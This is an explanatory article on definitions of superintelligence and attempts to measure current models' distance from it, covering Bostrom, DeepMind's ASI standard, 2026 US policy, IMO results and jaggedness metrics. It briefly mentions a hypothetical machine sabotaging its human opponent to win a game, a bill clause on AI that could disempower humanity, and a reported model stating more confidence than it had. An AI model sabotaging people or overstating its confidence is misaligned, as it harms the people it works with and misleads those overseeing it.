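# The distance between current AI models and superintelligence, and the attempts to measure it

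## What superintelligence means and why the distance to it is disputed

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect far above human ability in nearly every kind of mental work. Claims that it is near or far off come up in arguments about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing, how dangerous it may become and what governments should do about it. These claims are hard to check because nobody has built a superintelligence to compare today's systems with, and the usual definitions include neither a unit of measurement nor a threshold that a system would have to reach.

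### Two definitions

The statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than any human engineer. It could therefore design a better machine, which could in turn design an even better one. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion", and the process is now usually called recursive self-improvement.

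The argument relies on only one of the many abilities that Good's definition covers, the ability to design machines. If the argument is sound, a machine that beat every engineer at designing machines but was mediocre at law, poetry and medicine would start the same process. The argument also assumes that each improvement makes the next one easy enough to find, which the definition does not guarantee.

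Most later writers start from the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom says the chess program Deep Fritz does not meet this definition. Programs of that kind play chess far better than any living person, but they can do nothing else.

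That example settles an easy case. Harder cases turn on four expressions in the definition, and Bostrom gave none of them a number.

The first unclear term is "greatly." In chess, the size of a lead has a definite meaning because the rating system converts a difference in points into an expected score. Biology and diplomacy have no such system, and it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to be twice as good as a human at either.

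Good compared machines with the cleverest person at each activity, but Bostrom's "humans" could mean a median adult, a leading specialist, or a whole field of specialists working together. A machine might be well ahead of the median adult at some task and still far behind the field as a whole.

The phrase "virtually all domains of interest" is vague about how many exceptions are allowed and whose interests count. A system that outperformed every living scientist but could not manage a small team might or might not qualify as superintelligent.

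"Cognitive performance" seems the safest of the four because observers can see an answer, a proof or a design, but it is unclear whether all these performances reflect one underlying quantity. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay from the effective altruism community, says the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument is that he explains too little about what intelligence is. This seems too harsh as a criticism of the definition, since a machine that outperforms people at practically everything would meet it whatever the correct theory of intelligence turns out to be. The criticism is stronger when applied to claims about the distance to superintelligence, because a distance requires a quantity that increases along the way.

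### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom also distinguished three forms that a superintelligence might take, and the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki summarizes each in a sentence.

A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, "but much faster" (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*). Bostrom's example is a simulated human brain on fast hardware. At ten thousand times normal speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon (four years divided by ten thousand is about three and a half hours). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, points out that the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. Waiting a week for a cell culture to grow would feel like waiting about 190 years. The advantage is therefore largest in mental work, such as mathematics, and smallest in work that requires waiting for experiments.

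In *Collective superintelligence*, Leo and Pablo describe a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Companies and scientific communities are already collective intelligences. A superintelligent one would be, for example, a hundred million copies of one competent engineer, well organised and able to share everything they learn. Such a system does best at jobs that split into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. Some jobs, such as playing a game of chess, do not split this way. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet.

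The third form is the hardest to define. In *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo describe it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent", which in practice means that it can do intellectual work that people cannot do at all. The usual illustration is that no number of chimpanzees, given any amount of time, would work out calculus. One objection is that a person with enough paper can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, so people can in principle solve whatever a machine can solve, and the difference in quality is only a difference in speed. But the definition concerns what people can do in practice, and the steps might take a million years to carry out, and the person who followed them might not understand the result.

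The distance depends a good deal on which form of superintelligence is meant. Once a machine can do everything a typical mind can do, increasing speed and numbers is largely a matter of buying more and faster computers, but there is no comparable method for improving quality. It is also doubtful that the speed form meets Bostrom's general definition, since a typical adult given ten thousand years might still not find a proof that a great mathematician finds in one year. Bostrom answered that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two. That may be right, but the time this takes would then be part of the distance.

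### Human level is a different target

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches human cognitive ability across most tasks. Definitions differ on which humans and which tasks, so the term shares some of the vagueness described above. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude have been examples. Researchers compare frontier models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as five hundred mathematics problems with known answers.

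A model that is most of the way to AGI is not necessarily a good part of the way to superintelligence. Popular accounts tend to suggest that it is by presenting the two as stages in a single progression. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, for example, puts narrow AI first, AGI second and superintelligence last.

A machine can be tested for AGI by giving it and a group of people the same test and comparing their scores, although the choice of people can be disputed. Superintelligence lies somewhere above the level of anyone who could take the test, so human scores provide only a starting point for measuring the distance to it.

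Progress towards AGI also does not show how much further away superintelligence is. If Good was right, a machine at the level of the best human engineers might be a short step from superintelligence. If machines learn chiefly from human work and improve slowly once they run out of better examples, a machine could reach AGI and stay near it for decades. The evidence about how close today's models are to people fits both possibilities. A system could also be far ahead of everyone in a dozen sciences but fail at a few ordinary office tasks. It would not count as AGI under a strict definition, though in those sciences it would already have much of what people fear or hope for from superintelligence.

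### The word in business and politics

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, told investors in July 2025 that his company defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. This is stricter than Bostrom's definition because it says "every way" rather than "virtually all", but looser because it omits "greatly", so a machine slightly ahead of people at everything would qualify. In the same week Zuckerberg published a letter promising everyone "personal superintelligence", meaning an assistant that helps its users with their own goals, which is closer to a product description than to either academic definition.

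The US government moved much further from the older meaning in September 2026. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that American documents would replace "artificial" with "super" because "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A week later, on 29 September, he signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy papers, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order gives both terms the existing legal definition of "artificial intelligence". That definition, in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, covers machine-based systems that pursue human-defined objectives and can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing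 real or virtual environments", and it doesn't compare them with people. Current models therefore already count as super intelligence under the order, and a spam filter and Deep Fritz plausibly do too.

This is the basis for the objection that the government has only changed a label. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the president as trying to "rebrand AI with an existing term of art". The order justifies the new name on the grounds that today's technology far exceeds what anyone envisioned when the field was named seventy years ago. That may well be true, but it compares the machines of 2026 with the expectations of the 1950s, whereas Bostrom compared machines with people. A program could far exceed those expectations and still be worse at accounting than most accountants. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes Trump as saying that day that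 "the word super is the best word of all and it's the simplest".

The accord in that headline is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed the same day with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. It is a voluntary commitment to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The law firm Arnold & Porter writes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the text calls for these measures at every company that is "training and deploying frontier models". Despite its title, the accord therefore concerns present technology.

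American diplomats have taken up the word too. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's announcement that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, wrote that Trump and China's president Xi Jinping had agreed on the new name for AI. It is less clear how far Beijing has adopted it. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) attributes the name to the American side and uses "AI" in its headline on the Chinese position. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports the aims that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, listed before the Shenzhen round of talks, all of which officials could pursue with current models: avoiding misunderstandings, sharing methods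 for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and warning each other of serious incidents.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In late November he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. Neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details, and The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule could be challenged on free-speech grounds. The September order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition. Only Congress can enact one, as Arnold & Porter point out, and the order does not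 specify whether the proposal will be made public. A definition with a real threshold would immediately raise the question of which existing systems exceed it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have tried to write such a threshold into a bill, announced on 23 September 2026, that would ban artificial superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. The wording of the definition has varied. Common Dreams quotes a version under which the AI "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' own summary, requires only that it "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and includes systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Matching people across a broad range of tasks is roughly what others call AGI, and a prosecutor could argue that some frontier models already do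 it. A second clause covers any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which a system might manage through skill at hacking and persuasion alone, without being generally superior to people.

| Definition | Margin over humans | Which humans | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | far surpasses | anyone, however clever | all intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 2014 | greatly exceeds | unspecified | virtually all domains of interest |
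| Zuckerberg, 2025 | surpasses | unspecified | every way |
| Sanders and Casar, first clause | matches or exceeds | unspecified | a broad range of domains or tasks |
| Executive order, 2026 | none | none | anything US law counts as AI |

### Agreeing on the results and disagreeing on the distance

Some disagreements about how near superintelligence is arise because people are using definitions from different rows of this table, and they end once someone notices. Others continue even when both sides use Bostrom's exact definition.

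In a hypothetical test, researchers give a frontier model one hundred tasks that cover most kinds of mental work. It clearly beats the median adult on 95 of them, the leading specialist on 60, and a well-funded team of specialists on 10. Anna takes "humans" to mean ordinary adults, "greatly" to mean a clear lead, and "virtually all" to mean 95% of tasks, so she considers the model a superintelligence already. Ben accepts the 95% threshold but thinks the model should be compared with teams, since people assign their hardest problems to teams. By his reading the model is 85 tasks short, and further away if "greatly" means more than a clear lead.

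Both accept every score but count the scores differently, so a hundred more tasks would not settle their disagreement. They would first have to agree on whom the machine must beat, and by how much.

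## How far above humans, and above which humans

The distance to superintelligence depends on which humans a machine must beat, and by how much. Writers on AI have used at least five groups of people for this comparison, from the median adult to people with help from their own AI systems.

### Five candidates for "humans"

The median adult is the lowest of these standards. It works well enough for ordinary tasks such as reading a letter or planning a trip, but it is of little use for specialised ones. The median adult cannot translate Finnish into Korean, read an X-ray or prove a theorem about prime numbers, so a machine that does any of these badly is already ahead. A machine's lead over the median adult therefore depends heavily on how many specialised tasks the tester includes.

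Some researchers use well-educated adults as the comparison instead. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) describes a definition of AGI that divides cognition into broad abilities, such as working memory and reasoning, and compares a machine with well-educated adults on each. This raises the standard for reading and arithmetic but does little to raise it for interpreting X-rays, because a general education doesn't teach that skill.

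Good's standard was the best living person. Different people are best at different tasks, so a machine that only matched the best person at every task would have a range that no human has ever had. How good the best person is also depends on how many people have tried the task. The best living chess player is the best of many millions, while the best person at identifying an obscure family of beetles may be one of only three who have ever tried.

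Ben preferred organised groups, which can do work that no single person could, such as designing an airliner. Groups are not always stronger than their best member, though. Kasparov, for example, beat a team of 50,000 people at chess. The highest standard is people equipped with AI, and it rises with every new model because they can use that model too.

AI companies already use several of these groups, even within one document. In July 2026 Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5. On a task that involved designing RNA sequences, testers compared the model with 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. One risk threshold in the card is the ability to stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Another is the ability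 to automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic, assessing its own product, judged that Opus 5 crossed neither threshold and was not close to replacing the company's own research scientists and engineers.

### Grades of superiority

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, grades a machine separately in each domain, or class of problems. A subhuman machine performs worse than most people. A par-human one does about as well as most people, better in some places and worse in others. A weakly superhuman machine beats everyone most of the time and most people all of the time, and a strongly superhuman one beats everyone by a significant margin. The top grade is "optimal", which means that nothing could do better.

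Chess programs have reached most of these levels. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, with two wins, one loss and three draws, which is roughly weakly superhuman play. Today's programs are strongly superhuman. It is unknown whether any of them is optimal, because nobody has worked out perfect play from the starting position.

The scale needs an optimal grade because of games such as noughts and crosses. A child who has learned the game properly can force a draw against any opponent, so no machine can be strongly superhuman at it. If superintelligence required strongly superhuman performance in every domain, this game alone would make it impossible. Yudkowsky therefore requires a machine to be either strongly superhuman or optimal in each cognitive domain. He adds that the exception covers only play on the board. A machine trying to beat a particular person might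 sabotage the opponent, and it could far outdo people in that wider contest.

"A significant margin" does not specify a number, but Yudkowsky also offers a test that doesn't need one. Nobody, alone or in a group, should be able to predict the direction in which a superintelligence's estimates will be wrong. It may not know how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but a person should not be able to predict that it will guess 10% too low, because its estimate should already account for any reason the person had. Similarly, if a person can see a plan that would serve the machine's goals better than the one it chose, that is strong evidence that the machine is not superintelligent.

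Current models do not pass this test. Anthropic found surprisingly many cases of Opus 5 expressing more confidence in an answer than it had, so anyone who knows this can predict an error in the model's stated confidence. A machine might appear to pass only because nobody looked for predictable errors in the right place. The test also doesn't measure how far a machine that fails still has to go.

### Google DeepMind's standard

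*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives rough numbers for which group of humans a superintelligence would have to outperform, and by how much. Its fourteen authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, published the report in June 2026 and have since revised it. They place AGI at the level of today's median person on most cognitive tasks, which matches the "Competent" level in an earlier scheme, Levels of AGI. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are.

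Their definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) sets a much higher bar, requiring an ASI to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. A footnote defines the group's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve, whether its members work together or leave the job to their most capable member. In chess, such a group would let its strongest player choose the moves, so beating a badly organised group would not count.

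They illustrate this with tens of thousands of coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology, textbooks and other cultural products available in 2010. Such a group is about as large as a whole specialised research field or a big corporation. An ASI would reliably do better than the group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. If the group has 20,000 members, it puts in 200,000 years of expert work, and the ASI has to improve on the result within a year.

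Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances running in parallel. Even if one copy of a model is nowhere near superintelligence, a data centre full of copies might be much closer. The distance between today's models and superintelligence would then depend partly on how many copies the tester could afford to run.

A system that matched expert humans at a broad range of tasks, without exceeding them, would be well above the report's standard for AGI and well below its standard for ASI. Genewein and colleagues concede that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, and they don't divide the range between the two standards into levels. People could therefore cite the report either for or against calling the system superintelligent.

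The 2010 cut-off exists because people can do more with better tools and education, so progress in AI also raises the human performance that researchers compare it with. In the extreme case, humans could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. The report assumes that humans starting from 2010 could not build one in ten years.

Ten years would be enough for many other inventions, including a superhuman Go program. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached that level by 2016, six years after the cut-off, and a far smaller team had built it. An ASI therefore has to beat something like AlphaGo at Go if the imaginary experts may invent new machines during their ten years, but only human players if they may not. The description specifies what the experts start with but not which inventions they may make. In any field where narrow programs already outperform people, the standard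 is much higher if such inventions are allowed.

Nobody can run the comparison either, since experts cannot forget what they have learned since 2010. A tester could instead use a problem that a real research field solved between 2010 and 2020, but a current model was probably trained on the solution. An unsolved problem avoids this, but then the tester can only guess what the experts of 2010 would have achieved. Genewein and colleagues offer the description only as an illustration. They argue that exact thresholds are unnecessary because intelligence forms a continuum under the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of average performance over all computable tasks. That is reasonable for discussing routes from AGI to ASI, but stating how much of the route remains requires a threshold.

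Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI once it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. This would be more practical to test, because it requires only the system and willing participants, not a comparison with hypothetical experts from 2010. They decided against it for two reasons. It could set a much higher bar, since people might still add something useful long after machines had overtaken groups of unaided experts. The name could also mislead, because even if people could add no cognitive work, they would still be needed to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

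Another difficulty is that the outcome depends on how well the system works with others. A mediocre system that could not use good advice would perform as well without its helpers as with them, and so would meet the definition.

### A margin expressed as a statistic

Chojecki has proposed a formula for the lead. His scale takes its name from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilizations by their use of energy. It runs from AAI-0, fixed automation, through AAI-4, full AGI, to AAI-5, superintelligence. The tester sorts tasks into families, such as law or programming, and scores every answer between 0 and 1. The machine and a panel of experts do the same tasks under the same constraints. For a family of n tasks, the standardised margin m is:

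m = (machine's mean score − experts' mean score) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between machine and experts, so it is large when the machine wins some tasks easily and loses others badly. The machine passes a family if m reaches a threshold. Chojecki suggests 2, which is roughly the conventional 95% test in statistics. Coverage is the share of families the machine passes, and AAI-5 requires at least 0.95.

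Suppose a family has 25 tasks, the machine averages 0.80, the experts average 0.70 and s is 0.20. Then s ÷ √n is 0.04, m is 2.5 and the machine passes. With the same scores on only 9 tasks, m falls to 1.5 and it fails. With 1,600 tasks, a lead of 0.01 would be enough to pass.

The formula therefore measures how strong the evidence is that the machine is ahead at all, and a tester can raise the result by adding tasks. Bostrom's "greatly" refers to the size of the lead. Dividing by s alone would measure this more closely, giving 0.5 for the lead of 0.10 and 0.05 for the lead of 0.01, regardless of the number of tasks. Someone would still have to decide how high the value must be to count as "greatly" ahead.

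The tester also decides how to divide tasks into families and whom to include on the panel. Splitting mathematics into ten families while keeping law as one makes mathematics count ten times as much as law towards coverage. Chojecki allows "best-in-class automated baselines" on the panel in place of human experts, so a model could pass this part of the test by beating last year's model. The 95% figure is also unclear. The formal condition also requires the machine to pass every family, which makes coverage 100%, and Chojecki remarks that he keeps 0.95 as a reminder. In a later proof, however, he treats 95% as sufficient, which would allow the machine to fail one family out of twenty.

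AAI-5 has five further conditions, including ones on cost, coordination and the rate at which the system improves itself. A machine that outclassed every panel in every subject, but no longer revised itself or added tools, would not qualify. Chojecki also proves that a system at AAI-3, which he nicknames "baby AGI", reaches AAI-5 in finite time. The proof assumes, among other things, that every margin below the threshold keeps growing at some minimum rate, which is much of what a sceptic would doubt. The paper is a single-author preprint with synthetic experiments, so the formula is best read as a detailed proposal that still needs testing on real systems and experts.

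### One result against every group

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for people under 20, with six problems that require full proofs and a maximum score of 42. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, RedNote (also known as Xiaohongshu) and Huawei, announced perfect scores on that year's problems, Huawei with a system named Celia. RedNote's model, dots-note-3.0, solved all six problems, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42, according to the official scoreboard cited in The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026).

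The reliability of these scores depends partly on who marked the proofs. Xiaohongshu told reporters that it received the problems after the contestants had finished, allowed no human intervention and submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that the organisers marked both companies' solutions, but its named source is Xiaohongshu, so the claim rests largely on a company's word. Four more perfect scores, for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, have weaker support. An investor, Deedy Das, ran those tests himself, and Jurnalul reports that agents built on Anthropic's Claude did the marking, including for Anthropic's own model.

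People close to the contest had warned about such claims a year earlier, when Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported 35 points. *IMO 2025* (2025), an account of that year's event, says that consulting a few individual graders is very different from official marking, and that the exam changes so much from year to year that a fair comparison is practically impossible. The rise from 35 to 42 is therefore poor evidence of how fast AI improved. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* notes that contestants' marks are published even when they get zero on a problem, while a company whose model did badly could choose not to report the result.

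Even if the two perfect scores are genuine, the size of the machines' lead depends on which humans they are compared with. The median adult would almost certainly score zero or close to it, making the lead nearly the full 42 points. Most well-educated adults have never written a proof of this kind and would do little better, so the exam barely distinguishes the two groups.

The machines outscored 659 contestants and tied with seven. Their score of 42 is the maximum, so it is optimal on Yudkowsky's scale, but the seven teenagers also scored 42. The contestants are not the best living experts, because the age limit excludes professional mathematicians.

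The lead disappears against an organised group. MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026) lists two members of the six-person American team, Alexander Wang and Liam Reddy, among the perfect scorers. Contestants work alone, but if the six could have conferred and submitted their best answer to each problem, they would presumably have scored the full 42 points. The group Google DeepMind describes, tens of thousands of experts with ten years to work, would need far less time than that.

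It is unclear whether the AI models' results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) can be compared with those of individual students. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* explains that AI models often generate many solutions and submit the one they rate highest, which is like letting several students work separately and hand in only the best paper. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said at the time that the organisation could not validate the companies' methods or how much computing they had used.

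The International Mathematical Olympiad has six problems, enough for a family under Chojecki's rules, which require at least five. Suppose a machine solves all six. If the human panel includes a perfect scorer and submits that person's answers, every difference is zero, and m is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If the panel solves five problems completely and gets nothing on the sixth, it scores 35 and m is 1, half of what the machine needs, so the machine's seven-point lead would not count as superhuman.

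People using AI would also tie, since anyone with access to dots-note-3.0 could submit its proofs. The model scores 42 alone, and help from any number of mathematicians would not change that. On this exam, it therefore meets the human-obsolescence definition, which Genewein and colleagues thought might be the more demanding one, even though it has no lead over a well-organised team of teenagers.

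## What counts as virtually all domains when abilities are uneven

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority in virtually all kinds of mental work, and a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad covers only one. It is comparatively easy to test a model in a single field, because researchers can give it problems and compare its scores with people's. To test it across virtually all fields, they also need a list of those fields, and nobody has agreed on one.

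The list matters more because AI models are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, a pattern many researchers call "jagged". The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also reports that the best model on a test called ClockBench read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

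Among people, skill at one task is often a good guide to skill at similar ones, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. A school can judge a pupil's mathematics in general from a two-hour exam. Judging a model this way is riskier. Mitchell describes an experiment in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to simple word problems, for example that five of the kiwis a boy had picked were a bit smaller than the rest. Every model they tested in 2025 did substantially worse than on the original problems. Newer models may cope with such remarks, but testers still need many more tasks to be sure of a model's ability in a field than they would need for a person.

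### Drawing up the list

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of listing what an AI might be able to do. One is a cognitive list, which divides thinking into abilities such as memory and reasoning, as psychologists do. The list is conveniently short, with ten to twenty main entries, but researchers still have to show that a model that passes tests of these abilities will also do well at practical work. A list of human abilities may also leave out things that only machines can do.

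A list of practical skills is closer to what employers and users care about, but it is much longer. One US government database of occupations has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. The third kind of list records what people already use AI for. It may suit policymakers who want to track economic effects, but people tend to give models tasks they do well, so the list would probably leave out many of their failures.

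The length of the list changes what "virtually all" means. If the phrase means 95%, a superintelligence could not fail at anything on a list of ten abilities, since nine out of ten is only 90%. On the American list it could fail at 11 activities, and on the European list at 700 skills, which is enough to cover several whole professions. Someone would also have to decide whether all entries count equally, because a machine that failed at 700 obscure skills would be very different from one that failed at everything to do with caring for patients.

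*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) and a second preprint from early 2026 reject the human list altogether. The first describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities shaped by our circumstances, which gives no reason to expect the most capable machines to have the same mix. It proposes measuring how quickly and efficiently a system learns important new tasks, including tasks outside the human range. This avoids the need for a complete list of skills in advance. But somebody still has to choose the important tasks, and a system could learn quickly in some fields and slowly in others, so the problem of breadth remains.

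*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and treats "human-level intelligence" as too vague to be a theoretical property, because there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed budget of time or computing. Humans would not pass a formal test of generality either, since they routinely fail at large sums that any computer can do. This is a fair objection to a mathematical definition, but a weaker one to Bostrom's, which covers only domains "of interest" and not every possible task. If a machine far outdid people at all 14,000 skills on the European list, hardly anyone would refuse to call it superintelligent because the list was arbitrary. The choice of list matters most for machines that outdo people at some skills but not others, as current models do.

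### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI*, a widely used scheme published in 2023 by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades how well a system performs separately from whether it is narrow or general. The grades depend only on what a system can do, not on how it does it or whether it is conscious. Morris and her colleagues also wanted the tasks to have real-world value, whether economic, social or artistic, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for classifying AI systems.

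| Level | Performance | Narrow systems in 2023 | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
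| 5. Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question. For instance, a model's English prose is compared with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. A system is general if it can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

The table shows that narrow systems were far ahead of general ones in 2023. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was already at the top level, while the best chatbots were at the bottom. The placements are three years old, and the examples in the last column would be different today.

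A weakness of the scheme is that its column headings classify every system as either narrow or general, so it can't record that one model covers twice as many fields as another. *Defining AI Agents* reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised this split in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality, based on how broad a range of tasks a system has mastered. That would help, although measuring breadth this way would again require a list of tasks.

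A general system also doesn't have to reach its level on every task. A Competent AGI, as Genewein and colleagues use the term, has to reach it only on "most" cognitive tasks, which could mean anything above half, so it might be hopeless at dozens of ordinary jobs. The problem with the top level, level 5, is that it doesn't specify how far a system must surpass people. A general system slightly better than the best person at each task would qualify but still fall well short of Genewein and colleagues' standard for ASI.

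### Floors and spikes

In the 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues describe a system's level of AGI as a floor of general ability, with spikes of much higher ability above it. They argue that researchers should track both, because a model with a low floor can still have a dangerous or valuable spike. Highly uneven systems could transform parts of society long before any system reaches a high floor across all skills.

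A system that excels only at coding and AI research would not be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, but it could help bring about superintelligence sooner. Good's argument relied on a single ability, designing machines, and Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that spikes in coding and AI research ability could be a sign of recursive self-improvement.

Morris and colleagues hypothesize that unevenness can also make a system safer, though this still needs testing. A model with large gaps in its abilities may depend on people to fill them, which limits what it can do by itself. If its weakest abilities improve and become more even, it may be becoming able to carry out complicated plans. They think unevenness will probably last, but a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself whatever it was missing.

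To measure unevenness, they first convert the model's score on each task into a z-score:

z = (model's score − human mean) ÷ human standard deviation

A z-score of 1 means the model is one standard deviation above the human average. Scores above 3 count as 3, and scores below −3 count as −3, so that one very large lead does not outweigh the other results. The jaggedness index is then the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across all tasks. A model with the same z-score on every task has an index of zero, whether that score is above or below the human average.

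The worked example uses two tests. The AIME is an American mathematics contest with 15 questions, on which human entrants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, a z-score of 1.99, which is roughly the top 3% of entrants. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles, on which people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, a z-score of −1.02. With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the z-scores, or 1.50. The model's successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, so the average rose from 0.49 to 1.38 and the index fell to 0.91, making the newer model both better and more even by this measure.

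Morris and colleagues present these numbers to illustrate the method, and the numbers support few conclusions beyond that. The human average on the AIME comes from strong young mathematicians, while the average on the puzzles comes from people closer to the general public. Some of the measured unevenness would also come from the tests themselves, because they have different ceilings. A perfect score gives a z-score of 2.50 on the AIME but only 1.57 on the puzzles, so a machine that got every question right on both would still have a jaggedness index of about 0.47.

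It is also unclear how weak a system's worst abilities can be before it no longer qualifies as superintelligent. Morris and colleagues allow for "valleys" of weaker performance as a system's general ability rises, but they don't specify how many or how deep. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" doesn't set these limits either.

### The AGI score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) took a more exact approach in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and score each system from 0% to 100%. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognitive abilities that psychologists developed over about a century by giving people many kinds of tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

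Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, which the tester divides among narrower skills. Mathematics, for example, has 2 points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus.

| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
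| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total score more than doubled in the two years between the models, and most of the rise came from reasoning, mathematics, sight and hearing. The score for memory storage did not change. Its tests include asking a model to summarise the end of a draft novel it saw the day before, or to repeat a grocery list from an earlier conversation. GPT-5 also scored zero for avoiding made-up facts, which is worth 4 of the 10 points for retrieval.

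Hendrycks and colleagues warn that workarounds can hide some of these weaknesses. For example, a model with poor long-term memory can work from a very long prompt containing everything it needs, such as a company's whole code base. They call this a "capability contortion". It works for a while, but they say it takes a lot of computation and fails when a job requires days or weeks of accumulated experience.

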